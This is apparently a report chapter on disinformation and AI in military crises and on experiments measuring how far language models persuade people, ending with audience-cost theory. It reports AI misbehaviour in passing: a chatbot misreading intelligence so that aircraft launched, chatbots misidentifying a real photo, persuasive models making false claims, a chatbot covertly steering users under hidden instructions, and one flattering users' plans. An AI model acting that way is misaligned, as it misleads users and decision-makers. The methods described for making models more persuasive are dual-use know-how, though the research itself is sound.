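On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan. The two nuclear-armed states fought until a ceasefire on 10 May, and false material spread widely on both sides.

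The best counts come from fact-checkers. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) covers the 101 fact-checks that the Indian organisation published in the month of the conflict, 69 of which concerned the conflict itself. Of all 101, 65 (64.4 percent) dealt with old or unrelated material, such as footage of other wars, and only 13 involved AI (seven videos, three images and three deepfakes). Some of those 13 may have concerned other subjects, so AI items made up at most 19 percent of the 69 fact-checks on the conflict. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these shares describe what BOOM examined, not everything that people saw.

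The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* examines 437 posts on X. Old or unrelated pictures again make up a large portion of the false material, and people also passed off video game scenes as air strikes.

The most widespread rumour did not require AI. On 8 May an account on X claimed that the Pakistani port of Karachi was in ashes, in a post that drew two million views. Other accounts illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, traced the story in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) and found that at least ten Indian news channels had reported the attack. On 9 May the port's own account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, and the port blamed hackers for the post.

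For a few hours, the Karachi story therefore seemed to have an official Pakistani source. But it could hardly deceive either government, because India's navy knew it had not attacked the port and Pakistani officials could check the port themselves. Governments usually know what their own forces have done and what has happened on their own territory, so fakes about such things mostly mislead the public.

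A fake about the other side's losses is harder to check. On 8 May an altered video showed Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, admitting that India had shot down two Pakistani fighters. ISD found one copy with about 825,000 views and another with 365,000. Pakistan's air force could count its own aircraft, but an Indian commander who believed the video would have overestimated how well the fighting was going. In Fearon's model, overestimating one's own relative strength is the dangerous kind of mistake. There is no evidence that any Indian commander believed the video.

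Officials and parties also shared fakes. A Pakistani government account posted a video game clip that gained 2.4 million views, and India's ruling party shared footage of Iranian missiles hitting Israel as if it showed Indian strikes. On 15 May Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting a fake front page of the London *Daily Telegraph*, which consisted mainly of text. The ceasefire was already five days old, so no military decision depended on the fake page.

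The Center for the Study of Organized Hate argues that disinformation contributed to real escalation by shaping public opinion and diplomatic narratives, but it does not identify a strike or order that resulted from a particular falsehood. Each side already had a reason to fire, either the Pahalgam attack or the other side's last strike. Public anger may have made it harder for either government to stop, but the ceasefire came less than two days after the Karachi rumour.

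### The wars with Iran

AI's share of the fakes rose sharply a month later, when Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, although the fact-checkers counted differently from those who studied the May fakes. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that for the first time in a major conflict, AI produced more of the false material than older methods did. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, the three most popular fake videos together drew more than 100 million views.

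More fabricated material appeared during the American and Israeli war against Iran that began in February 2026. In two weeks *The New York Times* identified over 110 deepfakes with a pro-Iranian message, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Most showed battles and missile strikes, so they were mainly the product of video generators, and language models could at most have added captions and commentary. Some of the people behind such material only wanted money. X found that one man in Pakistan had been posting AI-made war videos from 31 hacked accounts.

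One of these videos, which showed the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire, reached President Trump, who believed it until a general told him the ship was undamaged. Of the public fakes of recent years, this one got closest to someone who could order a major attack. One conversation was enough to correct Trump because the navy knew the state of its own ship. A false video of events inside an Iranian command post would have been harder to disprove.

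Fakes about real events were harder to dismiss. Iran struck the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain on 28 February, and the next day the state-linked *Tehran Times* posted an AI-made picture that exaggerated the damage. A former American national security adviser also repeated a plain rumour that Alireza Arafi, one of three men then governing Iran, had died in an air strike. A government that believed this might have misjudged who in Tehran could accept a ceasefire.

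No public evidence shows that any of these fakes changed an order. A false message did cause American aircraft to launch that spring, but it came from inside the military, when a chatbot misread intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo.

### A forged telephone call, 2026

On 30 November 2026 an account on the blogging site Medium posted what it called a transcript of a phone call on 16 October between the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In the text they agree to keep Ukraine fighting until 2029 and to pretend to Russia that they want peace. They also plan to cut off Russia's access to the sea by taking Kaliningrad and Crimea.

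Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) lists reasons to doubt the transcript. The account that published it had posted nothing else, gave no source and described the original language as Japanese without explaining why. Downing Street told the fact-checkers that the two men had not spoken that day. Macron's office called the text fake news and blamed Russian propaganda.

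Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors on 3 December. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have "all grounds to believe the transcript is authentic" but gave no evidence, according to The New Indian Express' *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026). The ministry's spokeswoman called the transcript's contents extreme chauvinism, according to Xinhua's *Russia summons British, French ambassadors over purported phone transcript* (2026).

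Nobody has shown who wrote the transcript or whether AI was involved. A language model could have written it in seconds, and a person in an hour. The transcript claims to show a private conversation, which the two leaders would deny even if it were real, so their denials are weak evidence. Downing Street's point that it publishes accounts of all the prime minister's calls with foreign leaders is only slightly stronger, since a government planning to deceive Russia would leave that call out.

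The most dangerous lines concern nuclear weapons. The fictional Burnham says British intelligence is certain that Russia would not use them over Kaliningrad. A Russian leader who believed this would conclude that his warnings no longer frightened anyone, and might look for a riskier way to make them credible. If Russian officials wrote or knowingly adopted the text, as the French suspect, it deceived the Russian public but not the government, and the summons was for show. Either way, Russia's official response so far has been a diplomatic protest, the mildest step it could take beyond issuing a statement.

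### Lin's three hypothetical crises

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026) that the danger goes well beyond individual fakes. He counts false statements, provocative content, misleading true reports and material that merely distracts as corruption of the information environment. Language models let people with little skill produce all of these in enormous volume, so more groups can try.

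In the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin argues that forged material can also affect the people who control nuclear weapons by shaping early assessments and crisis briefings. Analysts have to treat each plausible false lead as if it might matter, which overloads them. A fake report of a very unlikely event could then trigger a decision with enormous consequences.

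He illustrates this with three invented crises, which Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists in its newsletter: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe set off by a NATO exercise. The choice makes sense. Chinese and Taiwanese forces operate close together almost every day, so a false report of a collision would sound plausible. North Korea might fear losing its small arsenal to a first strike, which would give it a reason to act early. A military exercise can look like preparation for an attack.

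Parts of the three crises have precedents, though none of the crises has happened. In September 2017, when Trump and North Korea were exchanging threats, fake text and Facebook messages told American military families to leave South Korea. A real evacuation would have looked like a sign of war. The US command there announced that the messages were fake, and North Korea is not known to have reacted. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer led the Soviet Union to put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert, and historians still disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were. Neither event involved AI.

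The closest nuclear case is from October 2022, when Russia's defence minister telephoned Western counterparts and accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets's view that Putin spread the allegation, partly with deepfakes, to justify in advance a possible nuclear strike of his own. At the time Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 soldiers from around Kherson. One photograph the Russian foreign ministry used as evidence was twelve years old and came from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency. The United States, Britain and France jointly rejected the allegation, and international inspectors visited the Ukrainian sites and found nothing. In this case officials made the false claim themselves, and the fake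 images only supported it.

The record supports part of Lin's argument. Fakes reach ministers and presidents, some of whom believe them for a while. But no government is known to have trusted a public fake over its own sources, so the record does not support his claim that synthetic content often has more influence than traditional intelligence.

Eight of the fakes described above, from the 2016 article to the Macron transcript, changed no military orders as far as anyone knows. If each had had a 10 percent chance of doing so, all eight would still have failed 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). With a 30 percent chance each, all eight would have failed about 6 percent of the time. The record therefore rules out only that famous fakes often change military orders. An effect could also still be secret, because governments keep their files closed for decades. The American study of the misread intercepts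 from the Gulf of Tonkin came out 41 years after the event.

### Genuine material dismissed as fake

People who know that recordings can be fake may also reject real ones. Politicians can exploit this by calling a real but embarrassing recording a deepfake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined both belief in fake recordings and rejection of real ones in Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary RSF have been at war since April 2023.

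Mohamed read the most popular replies to two posts on X. One, from March 2024, carried an AI-made recording in which the army's commander seemed to plan attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82.1 percent expressed distrust and 9.4 percent expressed trust. Only 10.3 percent of the reasons people gave for their distrust concerned AI, while 37 percent concerned the person who posted the recording. Some people accepted the recording as real and defended the commander anyway.

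In the other post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was an AI forgery. It was genuine, and 91.4 percent of 105 replies rejected his claim. Many people pointed out that the recording had overlapping voices and private jokes, which they thought AI could not imitate. That was a fair argument in 2023, but it is much weaker now that AI-made speech has improved, so the same claim would be harder to refute today.

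A third case involved wishful thinking. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that the RSF leader Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that every new video of him was AI-generated. He was alive. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, only 52.6 percent of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began thought it was real.

Mohamed concludes that people judge recordings mostly by their own politics and by who posted them. The evidence is weak because it comes from two posts and from replies that other users liked, and those users may not resemble Sudanese people in general. Still, the conclusion fits Jervis's observation that people interpret new evidence to match what they already believe.

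In March 2026, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died or been wounded, and some people thought a real televised address was AI-generated. Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a coffee shop. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says the risk "cuts both ways". Doubt about whether a leader's address is real can matter between states, because during a crisis a government needs to know whether the leader on the other side is alive and able to make a deal.

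Language models made this problem worse in the same war. After a missile killed at least 165 people, most of them girls, at a school in Minab in southern Iran, a genuine photograph of the graves circulated widely. When users asked about it, Google's Gemini misidentified it as a picture of earthquake victims in Turkey, and Grok, X's chatbot, as a burial of Covid victims in Indonesia. A foreign official who believed either answer would have underestimated how angry Iranians were, and might have demanded more than Iran would accept.

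The best-known case of a doubted video leading to violence comes from Gabon. President Ali Bongo, who had been ill abroad, gave a New Year address on video that many Gabonese thought looked unnatural and some called a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state radio station and cited the address as a reason to doubt his fitness to rule. The coup failed within hours. Bongo was alive, and later technical analysis found no proof that the video had been manipulated.

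### Denials, labels and moderation

Speed alone does not make a denial work. Qatar denied the quotations attributed to its emir within hours and still faced a blockade, while the Philippine government took three to four days and came to no obvious harm. The outcomes differed because of what the other governments wanted. A quick denial helps when the other government is willing to listen, because it arrives before officials have committed themselves in public. A government can also warn of a fake before it appears. Ukraine did this in March 2022, which helped many people recognise the surrender video as fake.

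A leader who denies that a port is burning by inviting foreign reporters to see it offers evidence that would be hard to fake, whereas a leader could issue a press release whether or not the denial was true. A public denial also doesn't counter an impostor who telephones an official in private.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer systems for generating text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a way that software can detect. An amendment gave the makers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. Publishers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their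 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules will catch careless users and honest companies but do little against government forgers, who work outside the EU or can run a downloaded model that adds no mark. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Text is especially vulnerable because retyping a passage removes any hidden mark in the file. Even perfect labels would have covered only the 13 AI items in BOOM's 101 fact-checks, and none of the old footage. Labels might also make unlabelled fakes look more trustworthy, if people come to assume that anything without a label is real.

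Platforms have moderated inconsistently. X relies on Community Notes, which are user-written corrections that appear under a post only if people who usually disagree rate them helpful. During a war, Indians and Pakistanis seldom agree on a correction. Of the 437 posts that the Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73, about one in six, carried a note. ISD found that the Pakistani government's video game clip got its note after more than 20 hours, and that the post about Karachi in ashes never got one. A fake video of Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" had a note within a day, and X marked every copy as manipulated. The two popular copies of the Chaudhry video had no note. Fakes of famous people are easier to check, but the fake that matters in a border war may show a spokesman whom few people abroad would recognise.

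In March 2026, X announced that accounts posting AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. That gives people who post war videos for profit a reason to stop, but it gives no such reason to an intelligence service.

Deleting fakes limits their spread but can destroy evidence. Because the Marcos recording had disappeared from YouTube, Zagrusvon could only narrow its release to a 24-hour window and could not say how many people had heard it before the government spoke. Platforms could avoid this by keeping a private copy of what they remove, with the posting time and view count, for investigators.

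## How much language models change what people think and do

Recent forgeries mostly tried to fool people about a single statement or event. A language model can also argue with people and answer each person's objections, in thousands of conversations at once. Large experiments have tested how far such arguments change minds, but nearly all of them concern peacetime politics, such as the minimum wage. Most test only whether people accept a message they receive, which is one of the steps by which a message could lead to war.

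### One conversation, measured straight away

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, because people's answers change slightly when they answer a question twice, even if no one has tried to persuade them.

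The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across versions of the experiment. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, according to the *Science* version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper, while a conversation with the same model moved people by about 9. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

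Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Changes developers made after that initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. In a second method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the separate model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. The open models they tested shifted opinions by 7.3 points without this method, and it added another 2.3. It also raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points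 to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Instructions also made models more persuasive. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Giving the model personal details about the participant added only 0.4 points, although much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each reader. A foreign ministry would not need the largest model or personal details about every citizen to use these methods.

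### Many facts, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive conversations contained the most fact-checkable claims. Across the different instructions, each extra claim went with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. They estimated that the strongest combination of model, training and instruction would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

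Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In the average condition, a model made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which about one (16 percent) was inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.1, of which six or seven (29.7 percent) were inaccurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. David Rand, a senior author on the study, said in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (Waldron, 2026) that chatbots move people by offering many factual claims for their side, but that "those claims aren't necessarily accurate".

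The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models probably made false claims because they were pushed to produce 20 facts in a few minutes and ran out of good ones. This is only partly reassuring in a crisis, since a chatbot that argues honestly for a tough line against a neighbour could still leave its reader with half a dozen false beliefs about the neighbour's army. Readers are also poor at spotting false claims. In a 2026 study described below, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied.

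### Against debaters, canvassers and advertisements

A nine-point shift in opinion means little without knowing how far a person could move opinion in the same position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Prizes ran up to £1,000. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

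| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. The models' advantage came from speed and length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made a model's replies as short and slow as a debater's, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12 and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation that claims matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their number, because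 the replies also became slower and shorter.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies against campaign advertising on 19,145 Americans. In the first of two experiments, talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Telling models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models markedly less so. The comparison with videos favours the chatbots, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation included 614 words from the chatbot, which take more than two minutes to read.

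Opinions on a famous politician are harder to move. In an experiment on the 2024 American election, summarised in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was still about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. The effect was about 10 points in experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

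### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to be argued with. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

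The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The uncertainty range for the covert effect extends down to zero.

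The gap exists partly because the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never came across the subject, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But people who did receive the argument moved by only about 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot said a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and it worked them into discussions of other subjects.

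The third of participants with the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The estimated effect was about three times as large as the overall one among people whose last opening came within a day of the final survey, although the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

Secrecy had no detectable benefit in the experiment. Participants who used the covert chatbot were more likely to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. The open chatbot made its purpose far more obvious and changed opinions much more. These models seem to persuade people by holding their attention on one subject, which a covert campaign can't easily do.

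The same limit applies to any government that wants to reach another country's public. A campaign's average effect is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. If 2 percent of adults had a conversation that moved each of them 13 points, the national average would move by 0.26 points. A short post that moved its readers by 1 point would shift the average more if a third of adults read it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because people can choose not to talk to a chatbot.

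Language models make it easier to write posts and articles in bulk. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence campaign. In September 2023 the site stopped copying other outlets' stories word for word and began rewriting them with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, and a survey found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. The AI-written articles mainly made the site look real. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its most successful story, an invented claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

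### From stated opinions to actions

The last experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured donations, which, unlike ratings on a screen, require participants to give up money. After talking to an AI model or to one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

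*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of advice on how much people gave to charity. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They gave an average of £25.80 after advice from AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 after no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. Yet they rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

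The model's instructions probably account for most of the difference between these two results. The charity's chatbot was instructed to raise money, while the adviser was instructed only to advise and mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87 percent of conversations, against 47 percent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The stakes also differed, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away part of £97, even if the £97 is only a lottery prize. A chatbot that nobody has told to persuade may therefore do little to change what a frightened or angry user thinks or wants to do.

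Changes in people's opinions also poorly predict changes in their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real British petitions, with control conversations on neutral subjects such as recycling. The models did get people to act. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, such work shows that effects on opinions and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that the fact-filled conversations that change opinions best are less effective at producing political action.

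### Opinions about war and foreign states

No known experiment has measured whether talking to a language model makes people more willing to support military force or more hostile to a particular foreign state. The British experiments of 2025 included foreign policy and national defence among their 707 issues, but the main results pool all of them. Five other studies come closer to measuring these effects.

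Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how far the United States should support Ukraine against Russia, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). The study left out people who had already chosen the middle answer, keeping support at its current level. A chatbot that argued for the middle answer brought people about 0.4 points closer to it than a control chatbot did, and some of the effect remained a month later. Most people did not change their answer at all. The comparison probably overstates the persuasive chatbot's effect, because Walter told the control chatbot to leave people more confident in the view they already held. Few participants clicked a link at the end to contact their representative in Congress, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

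A public that wants to send weapons to an ally does not necessarily want to go to war itself. Walter found that a few minutes with a chatbot can shift people's stated views on a real war, in this case towards moderation. The most committed supporters of Ukraine were more likely to soften their position.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia, used GPT-3 to write new articles on the same themes, and showed them to 8,221 Americans. Of the people who had not read an article on a theme, 24.4 percent agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who had read a GPT-3 article and 47.4 percent of those who had read the original propaganda. The claims included that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack to justify bombing a Syrian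 air base, and that it had attacked Syria to seize oil.

Americans who believed those claims would probably be less willing to support a war. A government usually wants the enemy's public to doubt the war and its own public to support it, so the messages most likely to make people want to fight come from their own side or from a third party that hopes two other states will fight. By testing foreign propaganda, researchers have in effect tested messages that make people doubt a war, but they have not tested messages that make people want to fight.

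*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) comes closer to showing people being roused. It quotes participants in an experiment where a chatbot argued for more American military spending. One who agreed wrote that "Nobody will mess with the United States if we have the best military." Others became more opposed to extra spending. An average can hide such a split, and a split public may matter as much to a government as a small shift in the average.

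Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate government surveillance and social media with the same model. Half the participants believed that an American company had made it, and half believed that a Chinese company had. Those who thought the model was Chinese trusted its intentions less before the debate, but its arguments changed their views just as much. The model's supposed origin might matter much more during a crisis, such as after a collision between Chinese and American ships.

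Models have also made people feel more warmly toward foreigners. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), 554 people in Britain talked to a model in one of several ways. A role-play exercise raised support for refugees by 9.7 percentage points, while correcting false beliefs about refugees had no clear effect. Nobody has published the reverse experiment, in which a model tries to make people hate a neighbouring country, and an ethics board would have good reason to refuse it.

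### Paid volunteers and a war scare

People in a war scare differ from paid volunteers in ways that could make them either easier or harder to persuade. A chatbot would get their attention more easily. Very few people bring up politics with a chatbot in ordinary times, and questions about the war in Iran made up only 0.7 percent of conversations on the platform that Velez and colleagues built. Someone who fears an attack tonight may ask a chatbot about nothing else and talk to it for much longer than the 14 minutes a typical conversation with a persuader took in the 2026 study.

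In a crisis, however, the public hears from its president, its generals, television and relatives all at once, while the control group in an experiment hears nothing about the issue. Some of those sources would contradict a chatbot. People also have old and strong opinions of a neighbour that has invaded them before, whereas Velez and colleagues chose to study basic income partly because people's opinions about it are weak.

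When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders had almost disappeared. This should reassure anyone worried about a slow campaign to turn one nation against another. But the fading matters little in a crisis as short as that of July 1870, when the French government decided on war less than two days after the Ems telegram. In a crisis that short, the relevant effect is the one measured a few minutes after the conversation.

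The volunteers were also unusual in that most were British or American, most had signed up to answer online surveys for pay, and most knew that a researcher had arranged the conversation. The experiments cannot show whether frightened people check claims more carefully or less, because researchers cannot ethically make people believe that missiles are on the way and then test how easily a chatbot persuades them. None of these studies tested ministers or generals, whose views matter most in a crisis.

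### How developers and the European Union treat persuasion

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious dangers of their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company measures before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act without human control, and OpenAI used it to rate its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion in 2024. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating in a 2025 study because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought a text was, which has little to do with whether it changes their minds. Participants in the charity experiment likewise called the AI's advice convincing and then ignored it.

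In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks in this way. It said it would instead deal with the problem through its rules for users, which ban political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. But five months later Google DeepMind added a warning threshold for harmful manipulation to its own safety framework, for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's rules for users also forbid covert influence operations.

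Companies enforce such rules mostly by acting on accounts after they notice misuse, and the rules seldom make the model itself refuse. In the first experiment of Chen and colleagues (2026), models from all four companies argued their assigned side in every conversation. That is reasonable, since people have many honest uses for one-sided arguments, and a request for a speech looks much the same whether it comes from a student or an intelligence service.

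The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs of whole populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would include campaigns aimed at a frightened public or at a defence minister.

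That chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to match GPT-4o took about 7.5 × 10²³, roughly a thirteenth as many. Anyone can download such a model and train it to persuade, and no company would see the conversations.

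## From public opinion to a leader's decision

Because leaders decide whether to use force, public anger can push a government towards war only if the leader comes to fear that anger more than the fighting. Political scientists study this fear mostly through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Voters, generals and party colleagues can all inflict this damage.

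### The price of backing down

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the greater the domestic political penalty for backing down. A public threat therefore helps signal resolve, because a leader who was bluffing would not want to risk that growing penalty. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down and can show its intentions more clearly.

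Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, sets out a simpler version. State B holds a prize worth 1, and state A can threaten war to get it. B then hands over the prize or resists, and if B resists, A has to fight or back down. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would lower each side's payoff by 0.6. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 to either side, so A's leader will fight only if he or she would lose more than 0.1 by backing down. B would rather give up the prize, which leaves it with 0, than fight a war. The outcome of a threat depends on how much A's leader would actually lose by backing down and on B's estimate of that loss.

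| Price A's leader would pay for backing down | B's estimate of that price | Result of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | B resists and A backs down |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | B hands over the prize |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | B gives way to a bluff |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | B resists and A fights |

In this example, anger that both governments can see makes B give way, and war comes only when A's public has become angrier than B realises. An embassy can read the newspapers that are angering a country but not people's private conversations with chatbots, although polls and demonstrations would show some of the effect.

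War can also happen when both publics are angry. If B's voters would punish their leader by 0.2 for handing over the prize, both leaders prefer fighting to giving way. A would not have made its threat if it had known this. But A still does better on average by threatening, unless it is more than about 91 percent sure that B's leader would also rather fight than give way, because the prize is worth so much more than the losses from war.

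### Evidence from surveys

Audience costs are hard to measure from history, because leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid threats they might have to drop. Tomz (2007) used experiments instead, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. In 2004 he asked 1,127 American adults to read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and 33 percent disapproved. In the other the president threatened to use force and then did nothing, and 49 percent disapproved, although the invasion succeeded in both versions. He also found that the penalty grows as the leader escalates further before giving up.

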